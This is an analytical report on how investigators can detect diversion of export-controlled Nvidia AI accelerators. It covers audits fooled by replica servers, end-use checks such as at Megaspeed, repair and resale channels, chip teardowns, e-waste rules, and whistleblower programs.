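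Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Sun's plea makes the broad account more credible, but no court has tested the detailed allegations against Liaw and Chang.

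Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1, and they held shipments and began audits as its orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He and others allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for all the servers it was buying.

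For the audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. The Justice Department says they staged thousands of replicas over the course of the scheme. The Californian broadcaster KEYT reported that, according to the indictment, one auditor did not inspect the replicas and Sun sent him photographs and videos while he was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense.

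That December, Commerce Department officials came to do a post-shipment verification. Sun and another broker allegedly transferred labels and serial-number stickers to some of the same replicas and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun then answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but has not said whether the visiting officials believed it.

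Opening and starting any one of the replicas would have exposed them. If all 2,107 servers in the August count were replicas, a random sample of one would have been enough. Comparing the labels with the sales records would not have helped, because the labels carried the numbers of servers that Company-1 had actually bought. The records help only if the inspector compares them with a number or key read from the electronics.

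Checking the building might have worked even sooner. Replicas in a warehouse don't show that a company has somewhere to run billions of dollars' worth of servers. The auditors could have visited the data centers named in the leases, spoken to the landlords and asked to see the power supply. In December, the Commerce officials could also have asked for the surveillance footage, which showed Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas for the officials' visit.

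A better technical test doesn't help if the auditor never visits the site or sides with the customer. An inspecting body could send at least two people who don't normally work together, forbid them to accept hospitality and require them to take their own photographs. It could also have a different team repeat some inspections. These precautions are ordinary in auditing, but they require staff and money, and a sales department may object to them when the customer is spending billions.

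The August audit took place about three months after the $510 million in servers had allegedly gone to China, and the government inspection about seven months after. If officials had opened a replica in December, they would have proved that the real server was missing and gained a good reason to question everyone involved, but they would still have had no diverted chip to examine.

### Copied numbers and servers moved after inspection

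In December 2024, before the Supermicro indictment, the technology news site The Information reported that people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips claimed to have passed recent spot checks by Supermicro. Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check on their customers in Southeast Asia. Some customers had reportedly put copies of the serial numbers on other servers, and in one case someone had altered the number shown by the operating system.

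These were claims by anonymous smugglers, who may have exaggerated their success. But the method they described is harder to detect than an empty replica, because the inspector may be looking at a genuine, working server that was sold to somebody else. A calculation test would not expose this, and neither would the number on the screen if someone had changed it. Inspectors would need to start the machine with their own software and use the chip's built-in key.

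Even then, the maker has to compare results from different customers. Servers that an operator borrows from a neighbor for a day are genuine machines with genuine keys, and only the sales records show that they belong elsewhere. Operators can also lend each other servers they own, moving the same machines from site to site ahead of the inspectors. To prevent this, inspectors could seal the servers they have counted or visit related sites on the same day.

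There is less evidence that companies move chips after passing an honest inspection. Tom's Hardware mentions US cases in which companies removed accelerators from servers after inspection, but does not identify the companies or the inspectors. Removing the accelerators would be easier than moving whole servers and would leave the racks looking full. Seals and an unannounced return visit would reveal the removal if the inspectors returned before the operator had time to invent a history of repairs. A seal cannot stop anyone from taking the chips, and the chips may be in another country by the time an inspector finds it broken.

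Nvidia has responded publicly to the smuggling cases in general terms. After the March 2026 indictment, it said that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective," according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). Withholding support inconveniences smugglers, since large clusters need spare parts and software updates. But the claim about enforcement is hard to reconcile with prosecutors' account of how many servers got through before anyone was charged.

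### The visit to Megaspeed

The best-known recent end-use check took place in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company that had bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspected that some of the chips were going to China or to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. As far as the public record shows, the check did not uncover any replicas.

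BIS had inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, and what it saw there added to officials' suspicions, according to Tom's Hardware, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June US agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out the check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation.

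These details come from a November 2026 joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The departments did not say how many chips the agents saw, whether they opened any servers or whether anything was missing, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the check succeeded. The departments may be withholding these details to protect a criminal case.

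The location may have limited what the agents could learn. The visit was presumably in Singapore, since Singaporean officers took part, but much of the hardware was elsewhere, according to trade records. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including 136,000 accelerators, according to a news report republished by the crypto exchange MEXC. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that some of the chips never physically entered the country, which limits what its authorities can investigate, according to ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026).

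Nvidia made its own visits to Megaspeed's data centers. More than half of the 136,000 accelerators were from Nvidia's recent Blackwell line, but inventory details shared with US officials indicated that its teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips there. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number unaccounted for.

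Nvidia may be right, because companies do buy chips before their data centers are ready, and Thairath Online reported that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. But Nvidia had sold the chips through its partners and had an interest in the answer. The two figures differed by at least 60,000 accelerators. A statement that they were all in the right place is much weaker evidence than a list of serial numbers that inspectors had checked.

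If every server held eight accelerators, 136,000 accelerators would fill 17,000 servers. If 10 percent of those servers were missing, inspectors who set out to test 29 chosen at random from the sales records would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The difficult part would have been reaching all the sites in Malaysia and Indonesia before anyone could move servers between them. The inspection would have needed help from several governments, but only a few days of technical work.

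Neither the visit nor Nvidia's ban seems to have cut off Megaspeed's supply. ABC Color, citing US media, says the company bought more than $800 million in chips for delivery to Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. The US government did not move to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, which restricts sales to them, until 23 November 2026. A week earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reported.

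Seventeen months after the check, the two governments were still trying to find out who had ended up with the chips. Wong said Singapore had asked Washington for information and had not received all of it, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. If the visitors had recorded serial numbers in June 2025 and shared them with Singapore and Malaysia, each country could have checked them against its import records and the machines on its territory.

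### Remote users and undeclared sites

An inspector can confirm that every server is present, genuine and working and still not know who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centers abroad without moving any chips. Since November 2026, data centers worldwide have needed a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026).

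Under this rule, a chip can be in the right rack and still serve a forbidden customer. Opening the server won't reveal that. Inspectors would need to see the operator's contracts, payments and user accounts, and establish who owns the companies named in them. The activity logs that Wasil and colleagues propose would help show what the chips had done, but a customer could still rent through a front company.

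Wong has offered to facilitate US checks on how companies use AI chips in Singapore. These checks would help find out whether declared servers are missing or have the wrong users, but they wouldn't cover servers that have already left for a country that refuses inspections.

Random sampling can't find those servers either, because they are not in the building from which the inspectors draw the sample. The maker's records may show that a server is missing from its declared site, but somebody still has to find out where it went. The nuclear inspectors Baker describes relied heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites. For a diverted AI server, the tip could come from unusual power use at the new site or from a technician who works there. The inspectors would then need the right to enter a building whose owner has never admitted to having the chips.

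## The case for examining chips that leave service: repair, resale, decommissioning and e-waste

Inspectors don't need a right to enter a data center to examine chips that have already left it. Accelerators fail, and someone has to repair or replace them. Owners sell their old machines when they upgrade, and recyclers take the ones that don't sell. The people who then receive the hardware have less reason to hide it than the owner did, and often don't know it was diverted.

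An investigator can also learn things from a used board that they could not learn from a new one seized at an airport. Nvidia's data-center boards record some memory faults, and these records indicate that someone has run the board, though not where. The person who brought the board in can say who owned it.

### From the first failure to scrap

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a server starts making errors. Nvidia's driver software logs a numbered fault code, and the operator takes the server off its current job. A technician restarts it, updates the software and checks the connections. If the fault remains, the technician installs a spare, which replaces either the faulty accelerator or the whole baseboard with all eight on it, depending on the design. The technician then returns the server to service and puts the faulty part on a shelf.

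From there, an outsider could get hold of the hardware at several points:

- **Warranty return.** The faulty part goes to the server maker or to Nvidia, whose staff read the serial number to check that the warranty is valid.
- **Independent repair.** A repair shop opens the board, tests it and replaces components. It may keep dead boards for spare parts.
- **Resale.** When the owner upgrades, a broker buys the servers, wipes and tests them, and lists them for sale. Anyone with the money can buy one.
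- **Recycling.** A recycler removes parts that still have a market and sends the rest to be shredded and smelted for its metals.
- **Border crossings.** Boards often change countries on the way to a repairer, buyer or recycler, and customs officers can open the shipment.

Reading serial numbers at any of these points would cost very little. Phone companies already check handsets against lists of stolen ones, and a government could require repairers and brokers to check each accelerator's serial number against a list of missing accelerators. But the government would need authority over them, and the check would work only if the accelerator still had its original serial number.

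### How many boards a large cluster sends out

The best-known public failure figures come from Meta, which recorded 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models and attributed 78 percent of them to hardware, according to *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster reliability. Another paper, *Morphlux* (2025), cites Meta's finding that faulty accelerators caused 30 percent of the failures, or roughly 140 of them. Meta was using 16,384 H100s. For a cluster of 10,000, the same rate gives:

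466 × 0.30 × (365 ÷ 54) × (10,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 580 faulty accelerators a year

Meta counted faults in the accelerators' memory separately. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so a serious fault can mean replacing the whole accelerator. Including these faults raises the total by about half, to about 870 a year.

Other published rates are harder to use because they count different things. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of accelerators where engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. It is unclear whether either rate is per accelerator, and in the table both are assumed to be per server of eight accelerators. *SIGMA* (2025) counts disruptions from any cause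 on more than 1,600 accelerators of a type still early in its life.

| Source | What it counts | Scaled to 10,000 accelerators for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Faulty accelerators | About 580 |
| Meta | Faulty accelerators and memory | About 870 |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures, taken as servers | 300 to 750 servers |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | Hardware failures after improvements, taken as servers | About 460 servers |
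| *SIGMA* | All disruptions during early deployment | About 12,600 disruptions |

The last figure exceeds the number of accelerators in the cluster, so most disruptions don't end with a replaced board. Even a server withdrawn from use isn't necessarily broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-accelerator cluster, notes that operators also withdraw machines that are merely slow or that they no longer trust. Meta's figures may likewise include faults that a restart fixed.

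A reasonable guess is that a cluster of 10,000 accelerators sends out several hundred faulty ones a year. Many more chips could leave if technicians replace whole baseboards. In the extreme case, where each of 580 faults is on a different eight-accelerator baseboard, 4,640 accelerators would leave the building, most of them in working order.

If failures were random, between a quarter and a little over a third of the cluster would fail at least once in five years. The true share is probably lower because the same machines tend to fail repeatedly. Vivo's engineers found that machines with earlier faults were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs.

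### Repairing chips that Nvidia won't service

Nvidia usually replaces accelerators that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The company therefore regularly handles its own used products. But it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and it has said publicly that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

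Refusing to service diverted boards raises smugglers' costs, but it also keeps the boards from returning to Nvidia, the company best able to identify them. An owner could try to get around the refusal by sending a faulty board back to the original buyer's country and claiming on that buyer's warranty. Nvidia would then have the board, but might have no reason to suspect that it had been diverted.

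Owners in China can also have chips repaired locally. About a dozen small companies there were repairing advanced Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It said it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. The other said it could handle up to 200 a month. The companies find faults in circuit boards and memory, repair fans, replace broken parts and test software.

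The repair firms' business suggests that the H100 and the older A100 can be worth using without approved support. The firms may have exaggerated how busy they were, but customers would have little reason to pay for repairs if the chips were useless afterwards. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without such support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." That may be closer to the truth for Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled racks, which are harder for a small workshop to take apart and test.

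An H100 on a repair bench in Shenzhen is strong evidence of diversion, because the United States banned its sale to China before Nvidia launched it. An A100 is weaker evidence, because it was on sale for more than two years before the ban and many Chinese buyers got theirs legally. The H200 could become ambiguous. The US government approved some H200 sales to Chinese companies in December 2025, and the first orders were arriving the following March, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. If Nvidia delivers those orders, an inspector who finds an H200 in China will need its serial number to tell whether it was sold under license.

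The repair figures are a poor basis for estimating how many diverted chips are in China, because the result depends too much on the failure rate. The two firms can repair a combined 8,400 chips a year. At the failure rates derived from Meta's figures, roughly 100,000 to 145,000 accelerators would produce that many failures. But industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply only 17,000 to 42,000 accelerators. Both calculations also assume that the shops always run at full capacity, and both include lawfully bought A100s.

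These shops would be good places to inspect diverted hardware, but US officials have no authority over them. Repairing Nvidia chips is legal in China, and Reuters' sources asked for anonymity because they feared attention from the US or Chinese government. An undercover investigator could bring in a board for repair, but that would not entitle them to inspect other customers' boards. Officials in a country that cooperates with US controls could inspect a repair shop's stock under ordinary business law, but owners of diverted chips would presumably then avoid that country's repairers.

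### Buying a chip and taking it apart

Anyone can legally take apart a product they own. Commercial laboratories do this as a business, buying electronics and selling reports on their contents to engineers, investors and patent lawyers. In 2024 one of these laboratories took apart a product it had bought and exposed what may be the largest known evasion of AI chip controls.

*Surprise*, from heise online, describes how the Canadian firm TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, an accelerator card from the Chinese company Huawei, and ground down its processor layer by layer to examine the structure. The processor was an Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI chip that a Chinese company was mass-producing. TechInsights concluded that the main die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Most observers had thought that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC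 made the processor.

The US had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020, and both companies said they had obeyed the rules. Huawei also said it had "never launched the 910B chip," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). That was true at best in the narrow sense that Huawei had held no launch event, since the research firm TrendForce said the Chinese internet company Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips in 2023.

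A laboratory can identify a chip's manufacturer because each factory's process leaves measurable features, such as the spacing of the finest wiring and the shape of the transistors. TechInsights used such features in an earlier teardown to attribute a Huawei phone processor to SMIC. Other firms can do this work too. The research company SemiAnalysis opened its own laboratory in June 2026 and started with another Huawei phone chip (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*). It measured a wiring pitch, the distance from one fine metal line to the next, of 32.5 nanometres. With more than one laboratory available, a government that disputes a finding can ask a different laboratory to repeat the analysis.

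The teardown showed that TSMC had made the die, but not how Huawei got it. heise online listed three possibilities: Huawei had stockpiled the dies before the 2020 cutoff, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through another company, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process very closely. The stockpile theory was plausible because Huawei had released a laptop in late 2023 with a TSMC processor made in 2020.

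TSMC's order records instead pointed to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to sources in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). As in weapons tracing, the die led to its maker, whose records led to the first customer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

In response, TSMC quickly stopped shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. By April, the department was considering fining TSMC $1 billion or more, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. No settlement appears to have been announced since.

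But most of the chips had already gone. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that more than two million reached Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Analysts had spotted the 910B in servers as early as 2022. Buying a card and tearing it down earlier might have stopped much of the production, though a very early card might have contained a different die.

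In October 2025 TechInsights reported that its teardowns had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware had earlier said that the 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. TechInsights also found older-generation memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei could have bought lawfully before Washington restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024.

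Laboratories can also be wrong about what the law forbids. In February 2026 NBC reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made chip in the S60, an accelerator from the Chinese company Enflame. TechInsights' preliminary analysis put the chip in a category that needs an export licence. World Journal's *代工中國AI晶片關鍵組件傳觸美出口管制紅線 台積電回應了* reports that after NBC asked about the classification, TechInsights changed it to "to be determined" and then removed it from its website. TSMC said that the chip did not meet the criteria for control and that the report had been corrected. TechInsights said only that its work wasn't finished. The finding that TSMC made the chip seems sound, since TSMC disputed only the classification.

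Teardowns work best when a company builds diverted parts into its own product. Every Ascend 910B from the same production run contains the same kind of die, so one card can reveal how Huawei supplied thousands of others. The maker of a smuggled H100 is already known, so an investigator who buys one wants its serial number, which leads to one sale and perhaps to the other boards in the same order.

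Such purchases would be practical in China, where traders openly discuss prices. In 2025 they were asking more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000) for a server with eight B200s, but an investigator could buy a few single boards for much less. The money would go to smugglers, and a seller who suspected a trap could remove the identifying numbers first. Investigators could also buy only the boards that owners are willing to sell, and an owner who went to great trouble to get the chips will probably keep the good ones.

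### When servers are retired

Data centers eventually replace even servers that still work. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate of its servers' useful life to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate from six years to five for some equipment because AI technology was changing quickly. These are accounting estimates, and servers can run for longer. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in quantity around the start of 2023, so on these schedules large numbers of them would leave service in about 2028 or 2029, and diverted ones perhaps later.

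Large operators often shred the storage drives from old servers on site, under camera, so that nobody can recover customers' data. The case for shredding accelerators is weaker, because their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A working accelerator also has resale value, so an ordinary owner would rather sell it. But an owner of diverted chips has a reason to shred them to prevent examination, and can plausibly say that it was protecting data.

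An agreement on AI could make the destruction of chips useful to inspectors by requiring owners to let them watch, as arms control treaties have done for weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of each other's missiles. International inspectors verify the destruction of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

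For chips, the operator would keep every failed or retired board in a sealed store until the inspectors came. The inspectors would identify each board as they would in a full data center inspection, watch it being shredded and report its serial number to the maker. If one of those numbers later turned up in a repair shop, that would show that something had gone wrong.

Dead boards are the weak point, because inspectors can't verify the identity of a chip that won't start. An operator could put a real label on a worthless board, let the inspectors watch it being shredded and keep the genuine one. To prevent this, inspectors could X-ray the dead boards or open some at random to check that they contain the right type of chip, though this would not tell them which individual chip they had.

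Witnessing also makes it harder for an operator to sell working accelerators and record them as failures. The two annual failure rates derived from Meta's data are about 6 percent and 9 percent. An operator with 10,000 accelerators and a true rate of 6 percent could therefore report 9 percent and sell the extra 300 each year without the total alone looking suspicious. If inspectors have to see every failed board, the operator must produce 300 convincing fakes a year. The inspectors' workload is manageable, since 600 to 900 boards a year is only 150 to 225 per quarter.

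All this applies only to declared sites, because an operator that has never admitted to having the chips will not invite observers to their destruction.

### Scrap and the Basel Convention

Boards with no resale value become electronic waste. The main treaty on moving it between countries is the Basel Convention, adopted in 1989 to stop rich countries from dumping hazardous waste on poor ones. Its consent procedure covered only hazardous electronic waste until 1 January 2025, when an amendment extended it to all electronic waste.

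Before a waste shipment leaves, the exporting state must notify the importing state and any transit states, describing the waste and how the recipient will dispose of it. The importing state can agree, set conditions or refuse. If it agrees, a document travels with the shipment, and the recipient later confirms that it has received and disposed of the waste. This gives officials in every country on the route advance notice and a reason to open the container.

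However, the procedure is designed to protect people and the environment from waste. Its forms describe loads by type and weight and don't list serial numbers, so a few hundred accelerators in a container of old servers would not stand out. When a shipment is illegal because of something the exporter did, the exporting state generally has to take it back, which could return diverted chips before anyone has examined them. The United States has the most data centers but has never ratified the convention, which complicates shipments from there.

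The rules also apply differently to used equipment meant for reuse. A working server sent to a new owner generally isn't waste, provided the exporter can show that it works. Since accelerators keep their value for years, most of those worth investigating would travel as second-hand goods, outside the consent procedure.

Environmental campaigners have traced where scrap electronics go. The Basel Action Network, an American group, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide about 200 trackers in old printers and monitors, which it left with recyclers and charities in the United States. It reported in 2016 that about a third had gone abroad, mostly to Asia. In 2025 the group used trade records to identify ten American companies that it said had exported more than 10,000 containers of probable electronic waste in about two years, much of it to Malaysia.

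These studies show that scrap often ends up where its last owner didn't expect, and that a cheap tracker can reveal the route. But they are poor evidence about AI accelerators, because the trackers were in printers and monitors, which are worth little and are thrown away in large numbers. Customs data also help little, because the international tariff code for electronic waste doesn't separate accelerators from other circuit boards. An investigator could put trackers in retired accelerators, but would first need a data center willing to supply them, and smugglers are unlikely to cooperate.

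### How an owner can avoid leaving evidence

A chip may run for years before an outsider can examine it, even if its owner does nothing to hide it. An H100 diverted in 2023 could have helped train several generations of AI models before it reached a recycler. Repair gives investigators an earlier chance to examine chips, because some fail within months, but the first boards to fail may be a small and unrepresentative sample.

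Repair and resale can also separate a chip from its identifiers. A technician may fit a new circuit board, or combine parts of two broken boards into one that works. Smugglers do this kind of work on purpose. According to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, the news outlet The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed a model with thousands of chips dismantled overseas and brought into China. Dismantling separates such chips from the server's serial number. The secret key built into the chip should survive repair and dismantling, but only a working chip can use it.

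A board with a genuine serial number can still be weak evidence if nobody knows who has had it. An inspector in a data center can testify to finding a chip in a particular rack, whereas a board bought from a broker may have passed through five companies, and its supposed last user can deny ever owning it. Investigators can protect the evidence from the day they buy it by filming the purchase, sealing the package and buying a second board for the other side's laboratory. These precautions are especially important for a teardown, which destroys the chip. TechInsights declined to comment on its first 910B findings, and published accounts don't name the card's seller, but the Commerce Department still acted because it could check the finding with TSMC. A hostile government without access to the maker's records would be harder to persuade.

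An owner can defeat all of these methods by never letting a chip leave its control. It can repair boards in-house, run them until they fail for good and then shred them. Commercial smugglers would find this expensive. At the 2025 Chinese price for a B200 server, each accelerator costs about $52,000, so discarding 580 to 870 failed ones a year would cost $30 million to $45 million. Having a shop fix them all at $2,800 each, the top of the range the first Shenzhen firm quoted, would cost about $1.6 million to $2.4 million. But discarding them would cost only 6 to 9 percent of the original price of the 10,000 chips, and a military or intelligence agency could easily decide that secrecy was worth it, though it would still have to trust the technicians who take the boards to the shredder.

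## The case for relying on insiders

An owner can repair its chips in-house and shred the dead ones, but it can't run a data center without people, any of whom could tell an inspector where the hardware is. Electricians connect the power, technicians replace failed boards, and contractors fix broken cooling pumps. Others arranged the shipping, signed the lease, and paid the bills.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for using insiders. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, states would put every cluster of AI chips with more computing power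 than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Whistleblowers would help find any clusters held back.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalized state project needs many staff, and that some of them may share the fear of superintelligence that led to the agreement. Their draft is meant to protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who speak up, along with their families. States would have to offer them asylum and safe travel documents, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts would not bind them. The draft doesn't set a cash reward, because other states might see one as paying citizens to betray their country.

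Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each way of finding chips is at different cluster sizes. For checking on another country, they rate whistleblower programs as very useful for clusters from 100,000 H100s down to 16, while they expect satellites to work well only above about 10,000. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they show the appeal of insiders, who can reveal a site too small to see from orbit.

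Inspectors can also seek out witnesses. The same draft provides for interviews with AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues would also question cooling technicians, data center operators and hardware vendors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that states could set up both interviews and whistleblower programs in less than a year, since neither needs new technology. They wanted interviews held on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. The 2025 draft instead lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which could frighten a witness into silence. In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 11 Iraqis for private interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at a government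 office.

Fear of superintelligence gives insiders less reason to report violations of today's export controls. A technician in Shenzhen who looks after smuggled H100s may consider the American rules unfair and the chips harmless. The technician would need another reason to talk, such as money, a grievance or a wish to emigrate.

### What an insider can provide

The simplest thing an insider can pass on is an address. It gives inspectors a reason to seek access, but they still have to obtain it. They can check the tip against the building's power supply, its cooling equipment and its tenants' import records. This works for a large site, but a hundred accelerators draw only about 125 kilowatts before cooling, so an ordinary commercial building could hold them without attracting attention. For a site that small, inspectors can ask the insider for details an outsider wouldn't know, such as the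 tenant's name on the access list, and check them with the landlord or a supplier.

Photographs also give inspectors only a reason to seek access. An insider may have copied them from the internet, taken them in another building or generated them with AI. Inspectors can ask for a new picture of a particular label with a code word they chose held beside it. Such a picture shows that the insider can reach that rack now, but not where the rack is. A video that starts in the street and ends at the server would be more convincing, but making one in a building full of cameras is dangerous.

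If an insider supplies a list of serial numbers, the maker can match them to a sale, as Gigabyte did in November 2026 with numbers from financing documents. The insider could have copied the list from an invoice, so inspectors should also ask which board sits in which server and which boards technicians have replaced. They can then visit the original buyer and ask to see those machines. If the buyer can't produce them, the inspectors have confirmed an important part of the insider's story without entering the hidden site, though they still haven't handled a diverted chip.

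An insider who takes a retired board gives inspectors a chip to examine. If the board still works, they can start it, check its built-in key and ask the maker who bought it. If it is dead, they can still confirm the type of chip and read the label. However, the insider may have bought the board from a trader, and one board is little evidence of how many others are in the building. Taking it is probably theft, and the owner may notice that it is missing. A technician could instead leave a working board in place and have it sign a random number supplied by the inspectors. The signature would prove that the technician had access to a genuine chip, but not where the chip was.

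Inspectors can get access to the whole stock of chips only by entering the site. A site manager or landlord may have the authority to admit them, but a technician with a door pass normally doesn't. Foreign officials also need the host state's permission to carry out an inspection, even when the owner invites them. Inspectors would still have to open and test the servers, because even a friendly insider can be mistaken about what is in the racks.

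An international agreement could let inspectors enter a site on the weaker kinds of evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, and the host state must open the site within 24 hours of the order. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the order needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, however good the insider's evidence was.

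### Chip cases that began with a tip

The Secaucus seizure is the clearest known case in which an insider led investigators to AI chips. A representative of the logistics company reported the goods, and the government had them three days later, so the tip did produce physical access. But the informant's company controlled the warehouse, the building was in the United States, and the chips had not yet reached a user. Prosecutors have not said whether the tip also started the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

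No published case appears to have begun with a technician or manager inside a data center running diverted chips. Insiders have talked, but mostly to journalists and anonymously. The smugglers who boasted to The Information about passing spot checks and the repairers in Shenzhen described their methods but not their sites.

The alleged Supermicro scheme is a reason not to expect too much from insiders. Staging thousands of replica servers and repacking the real ones in plain boxes must each have taken many workers, but no public account mentions any of them reporting it to the authorities. One may have made a confidential report, and some may not have known what the work was for. To a worker in Malaysia, an Nvidia server is an ordinary, lawful product. Far fewer people know that a server's papers are false, and most of them are making money from the diversion.

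Prosecutors can recruit from that group after an arrest, since defendants in US courts often get shorter sentences for cooperating. But the arrest also warns the defendant's associates, who may move the hardware before the defendant agrees to cooperate.

### Rewards and protection in US law

BIS accepts tips from anyone, but it has no reward program of its own. The US Treasury pays for information about money laundering and sanctions violations, and some chip smuggling involves one or the other. A breach of export controls alone falls outside that program's main scope. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) presents this as a serious gap in enforcement, although the law firm behind the site has a commercial interest in more whistleblower cases.

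The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a BIS program. Representative Kean, who sponsored the House version, argued that the agency often lacks the timely and credible information it needs to start an investigation. The main terms appear in Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*:

- a person whose original information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected;
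- BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days;
- fines from export cases would pay for the program;
- known terrorists and criminals could not claim, nor could federal employees acting within the scope of their duties;
- whistleblowers would get confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

A summary of the House bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, says whistleblowers could claim an award even if they are not US citizens, but only if the fine collected exceeds $1 million. They could also sue an employer that punished them.

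These sums could be large. The Secaucus goods were worth about $30.3 million, and export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. If BIS collected the maximum, a whistleblower would receive between $6 million and $18 million. Rounds modelled the program on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Wasil and colleagues recount that three whistleblowers there shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money.

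But Merrill Lynch was an American bank that could pay. An informant who reveals a data center run by a Chinese company with no assets abroad may help investigators a great deal and receive nothing, because nobody can collect the fine. The Act would therefore work best against American, Taiwanese or Singaporean sellers and middlemen. Sixty days is also a long deadline when goods are on the move. In the Supermicro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks.

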